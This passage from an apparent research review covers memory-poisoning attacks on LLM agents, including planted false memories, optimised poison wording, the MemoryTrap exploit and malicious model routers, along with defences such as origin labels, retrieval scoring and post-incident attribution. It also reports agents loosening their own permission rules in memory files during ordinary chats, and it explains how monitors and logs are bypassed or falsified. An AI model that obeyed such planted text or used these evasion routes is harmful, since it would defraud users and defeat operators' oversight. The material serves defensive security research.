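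Letta's two reach figures are almost equal, at 15% of tasks and 17% of trajectories. This suggests that when the poison worked on Letta, it worked in most of the sessions that followed. The core memory is a likely reason. In one trajectory, a poisoned core entry from the first session was still at the top of the agent's notes before session 20.

To optimise the poison, the researchers gave a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, the attacker's goal and a description of how the memory system stores and retrieves text. The model proposed new wordings and tried them in a separate simulated environment. Feedback showed whether each attempt failed because the memory system didn't store the poison, because it didn't retrieve it, or because the agent refused to act on it. Task-level reach rose by between 2 and 31 percentage points. On Mem0, the new wording survived extraction more often, while on Letta and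 A-MEM, most of the gain came from the agent obeying the retrieved text more often.

Optimisation also changed when the attack took effect. With plain poison, the agent carried out the attacker's goal more often in the session where the poison arrived than in an average later session. With optimised poison, it did so more often in later sessions on all five systems. On Graphiti, optimisation reduced success in the first session from 23% to 4%, while reach in later sessions rose slightly.

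The optimised wordings also worked on three models they weren't written for, though unevenly. Letta with GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved poison in every later session, but the agent acted on it in 15% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti retrieved poison in 38% of later sessions and the agent acted on it in 0.3%. Graphiti had the lowest task-level reach with all four models, which is some evidence that its design matters. The experiment changed the agent's model and the memory system's model together, so the results don't show which of the two caused the differences between models.

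Poison aimed at one kind of task mostly affected tasks of that kind. In the mixed trajectories, poison on Letta affected 38% of later tasks in its own domain and 6% of the others. The agent retrieved the poison about equally often in both (58% and 55%), so it was seeing the poison in unrelated tasks but usually not acting on it. The share of tasks affected fell over time on four of the systems, but on Letta it stayed at about 15%, even more than 30 sessions after the poison arrived.

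### Copies of the poison

Poison can reach a later session in two ways. In what Yang and colleagues call persistence, the session retrieves an entry that the memory system wrote or changed when the poison first arrived. In propagation, the session retrieves a different entry, which came to contain the poison when the system created or changed it later.

The benchmark reports the share of poison-retrieving sessions whose notes include only original entries, only later entries, or both. The three shares add up to 100%.

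With plain poison, between 18% and 40% of these sessions retrieved at least one later entry, depending on the memory system. With optimised poison, the range was 37% to 63%. No more than 18% of sessions on any system retrieved only later entries.

MemoryDojo leaves retrieved notes out of the record it passes to memory after each session, so the system can't save them again directly. Poison can still return to memory through the agent's actions. If the payments agent retrieves the bank notice and pays an invoice to the new account, the session record contains that payment. The memory system may then save "supplier paid at this account" as a fact about a completed job. Some systems also revise old notes when new ones arrive, which can turn a harmless entry into a poisoned one.

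Deleting the original notice would leave the record of the payment, which looks like better evidence for the new account than the notice did. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries together may make an instruction look like an established requirement. The optimised poison spread more and agents obeyed it more, which is consistent with this explanation, but the poison's wording could also explain both results.

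They did not delete entries and rerun the trajectories, so these shares don't measure how much a deletion would help. That presumably depends on timing, because a deletion before the next session has no later copies to miss, while one after 20 sessions may miss many.

### Poison that waits for a related question

*Hidden in Memory* describes an attack called sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker hides an instruction in a document that the user gives to an assistant, and the instruction causes the assistant to save a false claim about the user. The attacker can't see the saved memory or take part in later conversations. The memory has no effect while the user discusses unrelated topics. For example, a false memory about hotel bookings does nothing while the user asks about spreadsheets.

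The researchers built 700 pairs, each with a false memory and an ordinary document such as a news article, a legal filing or code. Of the false memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, and 200 were meant to make an agent take an action. The researchers delivered all the false memories with a single reusable template. They then tested 400 of them in new conversations without the document. Half of those conversations were on a related subject.

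For related questions, the full chain looked like this. The assistant's own model wrote the memories, and a separate small model chose which ones to retrieve:

| Model | Preferences: written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved | All three steps | Actions: written | Actions: all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 96% | 46% | 41% | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95% | 61% | 58% | 79% | 65% |
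| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 88% | 83% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 97% | 83% | 74% | 65% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99% | 95% | 73% | 69% | 83% | 66% |

GPT-5.4 writes false preferences to memory more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (94% against 72%), but it is less exposed to them over the whole chain (41% against 52%) because it makes less use of what it retrieves.

Sonnet's 3% for actions is low almost entirely because it rarely saved the false memories. It saved three of the 100 in this part of the test, and all three later worked. When the researchers put such memories directly into the store, Sonnet acted on them in 60% of related tasks, and the other models did so in 79% to 89%. Wang and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern.

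Unrelated questions rarely triggered the poisoned memories. The full attack worked in at most 1% of these conversations for preference memories and 5% for action memories. These low rates depend heavily on the small model that chooses which memories to retrieve. The researchers also tested an embedding search that always returns the five closest entries from a store of 40 to 60. It retrieved the action memories for at least 98% of unrelated requests, since an instruction about handling files resembles almost any request to an agent. Assistants that load their entire memory into every prompt have no retrieval step to keep poisoned memories out.

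Memories designed to leak private data were among the hardest to plant, but once retrieved, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind. The rate at which agents followed poisoned memories also varied by type of work, from 90% of tasks in server administration to 59% in corporate finance and 9% in social media.

Each test is one new conversation, so the results show that the poison outlasts the session but not how long it can lie dormant. MemoryDojo provides better evidence on duration, since its poison was still changing behaviour more than 30 sessions later. When agents didn't follow a false memory, most models ignored it without comment, so the user got no warning and the entry stayed in memory, which suggests that it could lie dormant for a long time. Sonnet was the exception, openly refusing in 49 of the 134 tasks in which it didn't follow the poison.

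### MemoryTrap

Cisco demonstrated similar persistence in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. In the attack, the user asks the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs, the user approves, and one package runs a script during installation. The script overwrites the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. It also changes a global setting so that the attacker's text enters the agent's context with each prompt, and keeps automatic memory switched on.

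Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into its system prompt, where the model treated them as rules. Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a fixed phrase, and the agent always followed it. They then planted false security advice and asked the agent where to store a secret access key. Without any warning, it recommended putting the key in a source file that the whole team would share. The effect carried over to other projects and new sessions, and survived a reboot.

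Anthropic has since fixed the flaw by keeping user memories out of Claude Code's system prompt from version 2.1.50 onward. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for the software-security foundation OWASP, one of the Cisco researchers names the flaw MemoryTrap and calls the change the right fix for the path they had found. The change gives a poisoned memory less authority, but a malicious script can presumably still edit the memory files. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats scripts running under the user's account as trusted, and that users are responsible for checking what they install.

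MemoryTrap also doesn't need the model to save the poison, because its script writes to memory directly. Getting the model to save it is the hardest step for an attacker who can only send email.

Cisco demonstrated MemoryTrap on one user's machine. In an interview with Help Net Security, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler warned that a poisoned memory might spread to another user's chat or to a subagent, an agent that the main one starts to handle part of a task. This could plausibly happen wherever users or agents share a memory store, as in MINJA, but no measurements show that MemoryTrap spreads this way.

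### Memory that already holds legitimate entries

Many attack studies start with an empty or nearly empty memory, so the poisoned entries have few others to compete with. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters by rerunning MINJA's patient-swapping attack on a medical-records agent.

With an empty memory, two attack questions and three retrieved entries per question, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient under attack, success fell to about 6% and 0% respectively. Raising the number of attack questions from two to four made little difference.

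Retrieving more entries brought back some of the risk. With five entries per question, the attack succeeded 20% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 13% for Llama, and with ten it succeeded 38% and 27% of the time. With ten, the search could return the whole memory, which held six legitimate entries and four attack exchanges. Poison reached GPT-4o-mini's prompt every time in that setting, but the attack still succeeded well under 62% of the time. So the legitimate entries seem to protect the agent both by crowding poison out of the search results and by giving the model correct examples to follow when poison gets through.

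This is far below MINJA's headline success rate of more than 70%, but it comes from a small experiment with one pair of patients, one test question and two fairly weak models. The agent compared questions by counting the character edits needed to turn one into the other, which favours records that mention only the right patient. In the original study, Dong and colleagues also mixed in ordinary questions, but they used several times as many attack questions, so the two studies don't cleanly compare an empty memory with a full one.

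Other evidence also suggests that a long history dilutes stored poison, though the effects are smaller. *MemoryDojo*'s 31 trajectories with a long history had lower retrieval and task-level reach on all five systems than the same tasks without one. Letta's task-level reach dropped from 14% to zero. Memora's fell from 8% to 5%, and the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of its trajectories. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence, also analyses this dilution formally. Torres and colleagues separately object that an earlier attack on web-browsing agents works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would stop it.

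Existing memories have little effect on how often an agent saves poison. The histories in MemoryDojo left insertion almost unchanged, and in *Hidden in Memory* they usually made only a small difference to whether a model saved a false memory. The headline rates for retrieval and action do need to be adjusted downward, and by more when more legitimate entries match the same question. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack, but records about other patients compete little with a poisoned record for retrieval. The payments agent is fairly well protected against false entries about a supplier with years of invoices in memory, but a supplier it has never paid is close to the empty-memory case.

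## How poisoned memory is detected and traced

An operator can catch the false bank notice at four points: when the agent saves it, while it sits in memory, when a later session retrieves it, and after a payment has gone to the wrong account. Later checks let the operator see more of what the entry does, but by then it may have done more damage.

### Filters on new entries

A write-time filter checks each candidate entry and accepts or rejects it. Dash and colleagues found that prompt-injection filters let through most poisoned entries worded as plain statements of fact. Even a much better filter would have difficulty detecting poison if no single entry looked suspicious.

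*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases that includes such poison. It is unrelated to the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues. The cases have three difficulty levels. At level 1, a single entry is openly harmful, such as a note that a company's software interface has moved to a server the attacker owns.

At level 2, the attacker spreads the claim over several entries. In the benchmark's example, one note records that there are two deployment environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address. Each note is ordinary by itself, and the harm occurs only when the agent retrieves all three, chooses the faster environment and sends the software to the attacker.

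Level 3 covers sleeper memories, such as an instruction that applies only when the agent prepares the end-of-month report.

Gao and colleagues tested ten models and counted how often the agent's answer matched the attacker's target:

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| Consistency check before writing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
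| Language model as judge before writing | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41% | 20% | 54% | 43% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% |
| Several methods combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |

They conclude that write-time filters have a structural blind spot at levels 2 and 3, but the results support a milder claim. Of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, the consistency check stopped about 90% at level 1, 56% at level 2 and 64% at level 3. The language-model judge did slightly better at level 3 than at level 1 by the same measure. One likely reason is that a dormant entry, such as a standing order to copy financial reports to an outside address, can still look suspicious when the agent saves it.

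Level 2 attacks are the more convincing example of what filters miss. To catch them, a filter would have to check each new entry together with whatever the agent might later retrieve alongside it. A store of 1,000 entries has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, so checking every combination is impractical.

Splitting the claim also has a drawback for the attacker, because the agent has to retrieve all the pieces at once. With write-time filters in place, the agent stored the pieces but failed to retrieve them together in 39% of level 2 cases. When it did retrieve them together, they caused the harmful answer 84% of the time. A preference for reliable sources does almost nothing at level 1 but cuts level 2 attacks by two thirds, probably because pushing one piece out of the results is enough to stop the attack.

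### Labels that survive summarising

The operator can record where a memory entry came from and limit which actions it can influence, instead of judging whether it is true. Information-flow control, a long-established method in computer security, does this by attaching a label to each piece of data. Anything derived from the data inherits the label, and the system blocks actions that the label doesn't allow.

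Agents rewrite what they read, which makes its source hard to trace. Researchers call this laundering. When the payments agent turns the email into a note, the agent becomes the note's author. A digital signature would correctly show that the agent wrote the note, but not that the account number came from a stranger.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a design in which the label doesn't depend on the wording at all. A monitor, which is ordinary software outside the model, handles the bank notice as follows:

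1. The email arrives, and the monitor labels it untrusted because of the channel it came through. The monitor doesn't consider the text.
2. The agent summarises the email in a note. The note takes the least trusted label of anything that went into it, so it stays untrusted however harmless it sounds.
3. If the agent passes the note through a trusted tool, such as one that formats account numbers, the result is also untrusted, because one of the tool's inputs was.
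4. Weeks later, the agent proposes a payment. The monitor reads the account number in the tool call and checks whether an untrusted memory supplied it.
5. If one did, the monitor refuses the payment unless two independent trusted sources confirm the number, or the user approves this particular payment. The approval covers one account and one amount, and works once.

The two sources might be the company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. No number of further emails repeating the claim counts as a second source. A genuine change of bank details gets the same treatment, which is reasonable because the finance department ought to confirm it anyway.

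The label restricts only actions with consequences, so the agent can still mention the new account number in an answer. The label doesn't protect an employee who then copies that number into the bank's website.

Louck backs the design with three theorems about a small formal model that has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. A model checker, which is a program that explores every state such a model can reach, established all three:

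- If the monitor decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation record that rewriting can break, an attack exists. An outsider's text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it.
- If the monitor doesn't attach origin labels at the time of writing, the security rule fails. Within this model, such labels are therefore necessary.
- If the monitor attaches them and follows the confirmation rule above, no untrusted entry causes an unconfirmed action in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

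The model checker also confirmed that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, even from safe states the model never reaches. Louck then argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions. The general case doesn't have a fully machine-checked proof yet.

All of this assumes that the monitor labels every channel correctly, that the attacker can't tamper with the labels or the user's approvals, and that the trusted sources are independent. In a test with three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, while one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time.

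The third theorem shows less than it seems to, because the condition the monitor checks before an action is the same one that defines security in the model. It does show that the check can't be bypassed within the model. In a real system, the hard part is knowing which memory the agent took the account number from. Louck acknowledges that the monitor might miss a value that the agent pieced together from several fragments while reasoning, as could happen in the level 2 attack.

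In experiments with eight models without a defence, direct poison succeeded 84% of the time and laundered poison 68%. A defence that scored content stopped all the direct attacks but none of the laundered ones. Louck's design stopped both, with no successes in 192 attempts for each kind of laundering, and allowed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation. It also worked with Mem0, which rewrites entries, because the monitor kept the labels in a separate record that the rewriting didn't affect.

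Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, track the derivation of each entry instead. Every entry carries a signature and goes into a log that reveals later changes. It also has links to its "parents", the entries that were in the prompt when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new entry. Labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new entry c gets its label from its parents p:

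trust(c) = maxₚ ( 1[w(p,c) > τ] × trust(p) )

The bracket equals 1 if the link's weight is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so an entry takes the worst label among its strongly linked parents. Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain begins with an untrusted entry (level 2 or 3) and every link's weight is above τ, the last entry is untrusted too, because each link passes the bad label on to the next entry.

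The theorem helps only when its condition holds. Suppose a language model estimates the weights, and they start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each further rewrite, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the untrusted label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. The entry then has no strong parents, so by default it counts as fully trusted. Raising the threshold makes the label disappear sooner.

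In their main tests, Ouyang and Hou avoid this decay by giving every link a weight of 1. This doesn't help if the software fails to record the parent of an entry the agent writes. A strict mode refuses sensitive actions that depend on entries without parents. By their analysis, it would also block one of four kinds of legitimate task, in which the agent acts on a reminder the user saved directly.

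The main tests of MemLineage use scripted attacks and no live model, so their perfect scores show little more than that the mechanism works as specified. A small live test used six banking cases with an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The attacker succeeded in all six cases without a defence and in none with MemLineage. In one variant, MemLineage replaced the attacker's account number with the one on a trusted bill, and the agent completed the user's task in four cases, compared with two without a defence.

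Louck reports that a defence modelled on MemLineage let through 47% of laundered attacks. But that version assumes that summarising an entry breaks its link to the source, which shouldn't happen if every entry in the prompt counts as a full parent. With that setting, the two designs look fairly similar, and both may give the user many confirmation requests, because an agent that reads email all day will mark much of what it writes as untrusted. Louck leaves open how often two independent sources would be available to reduce those requests.

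### Checks at retrieval

The most direct way to find out how a retrieved memory affects an agent is to run the agent with and without it, but this is too slow to do before every action. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs this comparison in advance and trains a model to predict the outcome.

The training data comes from stopping a task just before an action and continuing it twice from the same point. One run keeps the retrieved memories unchanged. In the other, a language model has rewritten one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction and keep the useful content. The comparison is repeated three times for each memory, and a majority vote determines whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack disappeared, whether a policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task succeeded.

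A model with seven billion parameters learns to predict these outcomes from the information available to the system before the action. Once trained, it scores every retrieved memory. If the highest of its four predictions passes a threshold, a larger model rewrites the memory before the agent receives it.

Across three benchmarks and three kinds of attack, this defence reduced the attack success rate from 20–77% to 3–6%, and agents completed more of their tasks. It added 1.52 seconds per task, mostly for rewriting, compared with 6.19 seconds for A-MemGuard, a competing defence.

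The scorer is less accurate than these results suggest. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model and a threshold that flags 10% of harmless memories, the scorer caught 67% of the harmful ones in the MINJA attack, 73% in AgentPoison and 55% in MPBench. About 4% of the memories retrieved in MPBench were harmful in this sense, so out of 1,000 retrieved memories, the scorer would catch about 23 of the 41 harmful ones and flag about 96 harmless ones.

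This is tolerable in a defence, because a false alarm usually leads only to a rewrite. The live tests used low thresholds, at predicted risks of 3% to 9%, so much of their success may be due to the rewriting model. A flag from this scorer would be poor evidence in an investigation. Pan and colleagues also point out that the training changes one memory at a time, so it doesn't capture harm that several memories cause together.

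A less resource-intensive approach is to watch the log of the agent's tool calls for a sequence that suggests poisoning, such as a memory lookup followed by an outgoing email. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) shows that this approach has a limit that no improvement in the detector can overcome.

If the payments agent searches its memory by calling a tool, and the false account number is available nowhere else, any successful attack must leave a lookup in the log before the payment. If the orchestration layer instead selects the relevant notes and adds them to the prompt, the agent makes no call, so the log contains the payment but no lookup. A detector that reads only this log then can't tell that the number came from memory. This is probably the case for an agent such as Hermes, which loads its memory at the start of each session.

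Leong considers the reasoning almost self-evident and sees the measurements as the contribution. When agents had to use a tool to get the planted information, all 289 successful attacks included the lookup. In a version of MINJA, the lookup appeared in all 80 successes when the agent used a tool, and in none of the 141 successes when the software supplied the memory. These trials come from a limited number of distinct scenarios. Leong had planned to show that exceptions occur in fewer than 10% of cases, but no single group of tests was large enough to do so.

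The detector also failed where the lookup was visible, because ordinary work leaves the same sequence in the log. For example, an assistant might look up a colleague's address and then write to them. Across 13 models, the detector raised false alarms in 25% to 58% of harmless sessions.

If 100 out of 10,000 sessions are attacks, even the lowest of those rates produces about 2,400 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 25 is real. Leong also tried flagging unfamiliar recipients, but this wrongly flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses. Requiring both signals still flagged 45% of them.

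Leong has withdrawn the paper's earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first-stage filter. The underlying classifier scored 0.99 at telling successful attacks from failed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But its inputs took only 22 distinct forms, and a simple lookup table did equally well.

Operators can avoid the limit by having the orchestration layer log each retrieval as a separate event. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for software monitoring, already defines suitable event types. With these logs, operators can see where the account number came from, but a harmful retrieval still looks the same as a harmless one.

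### Finding the responsible memory after harm

Once a payment has gone to the wrong account, the investigator knows which bad outcome to test for. In counterfactual attribution, the investigator repeats the task with one memory removed, checks whether the bad outcome still occurs, then restores that memory and removes the next one.

In an invented example, the payments agent had retrieved three notes. One is the false bank notice. Another is a genuine preference, "pay this supplier without asking me first". The third records that invoices arrive on the first of the month. The investigator runs the task ten times for each removal, because the model's choices are partly random, and uses a test copy of the payment system. The last column repeats the exercise at a later date, when memory also contains a record of the first wrong payment:

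| Removed from memory | Wrong payments, first investigation | Wrong payments, later investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False bank notice | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| "Pay without asking" | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Invoice date | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Record of the wrong payment | – | 9 of 10 |
| Notice and payment record together | – | 0 of 10 |

A memory's influence is how much the rate of wrong payments drops when the memory is missing. In the first investigation, the false notice scores 0.9 and the invoice date scores 0. The genuine preference isn't poison, but it helped to cause the payment. It scores 0.8 because without it the agent asks the finance department, which spots the fraud.

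In the later investigation, the genuine preference wrongly becomes the highest-scoring memory, at 0.9. The notice and the payment record each score only 0.1, because either is enough to mislead the agent when the other is gone. An investigator who deleted the top-scoring memory would remove the user's real instruction and leave both poisoned entries in place.

Removing memories in pairs exposes the problem. Gao and colleagues calculate an interaction score for two memories by adding the influence of removing each one alone and subtracting the influence of removing both. For the notice and the payment record, this gives 0.1 + 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.8, and the negative sign shows that each can substitute for the other. If two fragments are harmful only in combination, removing either one prevents the harm, so the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. The average score in the benchmark's level 2 cases was 0.18.

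*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines an influence score, measured by removing one memory at a time, with an anomaly score, which is higher when a memory contradicts others on similar subjects. The overall suspicion score is 60% influence and 40% anomaly, and the system deletes the highest-scoring memories after examining all the harmful events.

They tested this on MINJA attacks against a question-answering agent, with 20% of the memory poisoned, and a shopping agent, with 15% poisoned:

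| Agent and model | Attack success before | After, using influence alone | After, using both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 34% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 28% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 48% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 46% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 46% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of memories at random didn't help, so the ranking clearly does. But there are good reasons to doubt that attack success would fall to 0% elsewhere. The result depends heavily on the 60–40 split. With GPT-4o on questions, attack success was still 34% with a 40–60 split and 29% with an 80–20 split. Since both nearby splits did much worse, the 60–40 split may just happen to suit this test. Tan and colleagues also give two figures for DeepSeek on questions at the same level of poisoning, 10% in one place and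 0% in another.

The investigator in this test also has unusually good information about what went wrong. The scoring rule for questions checks for the particular answer labels that the attack produces, and the one for shopping checks for the attacker's product. A wrong bank account would be just as easy to spot, but subtly bad advice would be harder.

The method fails when too much of the memory is poisoned. With a quarter of it poisoned, attack success on questions was still 40% to 70% after the clean-up, close to the rate before it. The shopping agent recovered completely when 15% of its memory was poisoned, but hardly at all at 24%. Tan and colleagues say this happens because, much as in the invented example, poisoned memories support one another, so removing one changes little, and they stop looking unusual. They suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory instead. The method's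 success probably depends on the share of poison among memories on the same subject, not in the whole store.

Direct replay requires one run for each memory retrieved in each harmful event. Thirty wrong payments with five memories each need 150 replays, or 1,500 if the investigator repeats each one ten times. Pan and colleagues found direct replay about 20 times slower than DriftGuard, which doesn't matter much in an investigation that can run overnight. Testing every pair of memories as well would triple the number of replays, because five memories form ten pairs.

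Tan and colleagues warn that the system may delete useful memories, but they don't measure how often it does. In their tests, the agent recovers on the questions under attack, which requires some good memories to survive, but its performance on everything else is unknown.

Replay also requires a record of the request, the contents of memory at the time and, ideally, what the agent retrieved. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few describe records protected against tampering. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain of provenance. They also distinguish what caused an action from what justified it, which an investigator can easily confuse. A false memory can cause an action without being evidence that the action was justified.

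### Harmful changes with no attacker

The agent may also have saved the note "pay this supplier without asking me first" by mistake, turning a hurried manager's remark about a single invoice into a permanent rule. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, studied this kind of error by simulating ordinary 24-turn conversations with OpenClaw, running on four models.

They then examined the agent's memory and instruction files for changes that made it less careful. Their harm score counts changes that weaken the need for permission, widen the use of tools or let the agent skip safety checks, with more weight for files that have more influence on behaviour. For comparison, they added a single injected message to the same conversations in four different ways:

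| Model | Harm score, ordinary conversation | Harm score, with one injected message |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 to 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 to 7.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.9 | 3.7 to 5.0 |

The injected message changed the score surprisingly little. The conversations with an injection also contain all the ordinary turns, so most of their score probably comes from those turns. On every model, conversations with at least one type of injection scored lower than the ordinary conversation.

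The score measures risky text in memory, not harm that an agent later does. GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations around patterns the researchers had chosen, so the table doesn't measure how often this happens to real users. However, Xu and colleagues found the same problem in tests that started from real users' interactions.

A dangerous entry in memory therefore isn't proof of an attack. Its wording may not help an investigator, since an agent that overgeneralises a user's remark can write the same sentence an attacker would want. The useful evidence is whether the entry traces back to an outside email or to something the user typed. Origin labels can provide that evidence, but they wouldn't have prevented the change, because everything in the conversation came from a trusted person.

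Xu and colleagues propose StateGuard, a defence that doesn't depend on the source. After a conversation, it compares the memory files with their earlier versions, uses one or more language models to review the differences, and reverses the edits they flag as dangerous. This brought the harm score close to zero for all four models. It also reversed many harmless edits, which the researchers accept for the sake of caution, so a reversed edit doesn't prove there was an attack.

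This kind of review could still miss a permission that loosens slightly in each conversation, because no single change would look alarming. Comparing the current files with a copy from a month earlier would show the total change.

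## What an attacker who controls the orchestration layer can change

Whoever sent the false bank notice could only send the agent text, and depended on the agent to save it, retrieve it and act on it. An attacker who controls the orchestration layer can write to memory and add text to prompts directly. Even if the model chooses the right account, the attacker can change the account number before the payment goes out.

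A weaker attacker might control only one subagent, or the label that identifies a subagent's model to the main agent. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that main agents acted on a risky subagent's response in 72% of the cases where another subagent contradicted it. This attacker still needs the main agent to make a bad decision.

### What the layer can see, change and hide

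Many agents reach their model through a router, also called a relay or gateway, which passes requests to one of several model providers and returns the responses. People use routers to manage many providers with one key, save money, or get access in regions where providers don't sell directly. A router does only part of the orchestration layer's work, but an attacker who controls it already has a great deal of power.

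The router can read the agent's traffic despite encryption. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. Between the two connections, the router holds the prompts, tool results, passwords and responses as plain text. There may be several routers in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post on router attacks, describes a reseller who buys from an aggregator, which uses a larger router. The user configures only the first router and can't see the others.

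An attacker in this position can rewrite traffic in both directions. An altered request can contain instructions that neither the user nor the developer wrote, and an altered response can contain a tool call that the model never made. The attacker can therefore write to long-term memory even without access to the store. With Anthropic's memory tool, for example, a malicious router could add a tool call that saves the false bank notice. The notice would remain in memory after the company switched to a router the attacker didn't control.

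The orchestration layer also holds credentials, which may give access to the model provider, the mailbox, the payment system and the memory store. An attacker who copies them can keep using them after the company cleans the server. Credentials can also leak without anyone taking over the layer. LiteLLM, a popular open-source router that companies can host themselves, had a flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address of their choice. Fixed versions came out in August 2026, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

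The orchestration layer often also writes the logs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents use a simple log file, which malicious skills or tools can overwrite. An investigator who replays a session from a falsified log will not reproduce what actually happened.

Defences such as Louck's monitor don't help if the attacker puts the account number directly into the tool call, because the monitor then has no untrusted memory to detect. An attacker who controls the monitor can also switch it off.

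### Reach by store

How much the attacker can change beyond the current session depends on the permissions of the account that runs the layer. The table compares three deployments:

- **Hosted model.** The company runs the orchestration layer and calls a provider's model through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to the provider.
- **Separate duties.** The company hosts the model itself, with different accounts for the orchestration layer, the model server, and training and deployment.
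- **One account.** The company hosts the model itself, and a single administrator account does everything.

"Via another process" means that the attacker can supply input, but other software or a person decides what to store.

| Store | Hosted model | Self-hosted, separate duties | Self-hosted, one account | Permission that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt and response | Direct | Direct | Direct | Control of the layer's own software |
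| Long-term memory and summaries | Direct | Direct | Direct | Write access to the memory store |
| Skill files | Direct | Via another process: a reviewer publishes them | Direct | Write access to the skill folder |
| Semantic cache kept by the application | Direct | Direct | Direct | Write access to the cache database |
| KV cache | Via another process: the provider's server computes entries from prompts | Via another process: the model server computes entries from prompts | Direct | Administrator access to the model server |
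| Existing checkpoint | Unreachable | Unreachable | Direct | Write access to the checkpoint files |
| Checkpoint that the company's applications use by default | Unreachable with a key that only requests answers; via another process with wider rights | Unreachable, unless the company trains on agent sessions | Direct | Fine-tuning, model-registry or deployment rights |
| Agent logs | Direct | Via another process: a log service accepts new entries only | Direct | Right to edit or delete log entries |

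These entries are based on what each permission typically allows, but real deployments differ. For example, if agents have read-only access to a company-wide memory store, an attacker with the layer's credentials can't change it. An operator can check each entry by trying a harmless write from the layer's account.

API access alone isn't enough to overwrite a provider's weights, because the API has no operation that writes to the provider's checkpoint. A request for an answer only sends text to the model server and gets text back. An attacker whose key is limited to such requests can change what the model reads and what the agent receives, but not the model's weights.

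An attacker whose API key has fine-tuning rights can also switch the agent to weights that the attacker has influenced. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on the customer's own examples. The provider runs the training and saves the result as a new model, leaving the original unchanged. The attacker can choose the examples, then change the model name in the agent's requests so that the new model answers them.

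Write access to a model registry, the catalogue that records which checkpoint is the approved version, has a similar effect. An attacker can point the "current" entry at another checkpoint, and every application that requests the current version will then receive that checkpoint. An investigator who compares the old checkpoint file with a trusted copy will find no difference, so they also need to check which file the server actually loaded.

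Even without these rights, the attacker may be able to send the agent's requests to a different model, because the layer routes those requests. Network rules that limit which addresses the layer can contact make this harder, but they don't help if the key already gives access to several models at the same provider.

### How often routers abuse their position

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers bought through online shops and marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every tool call the router returned and observed the results. They also sent canary credentials through the routers. These are working keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use is a sign of theft.

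Nine routers, one paid and eight free, changed tool calls so that they ran malicious code. Seventeen free routers led to later use of a canary credential for Amazon's cloud service, a kind of abuse that left the traffic unchanged. One also emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50.

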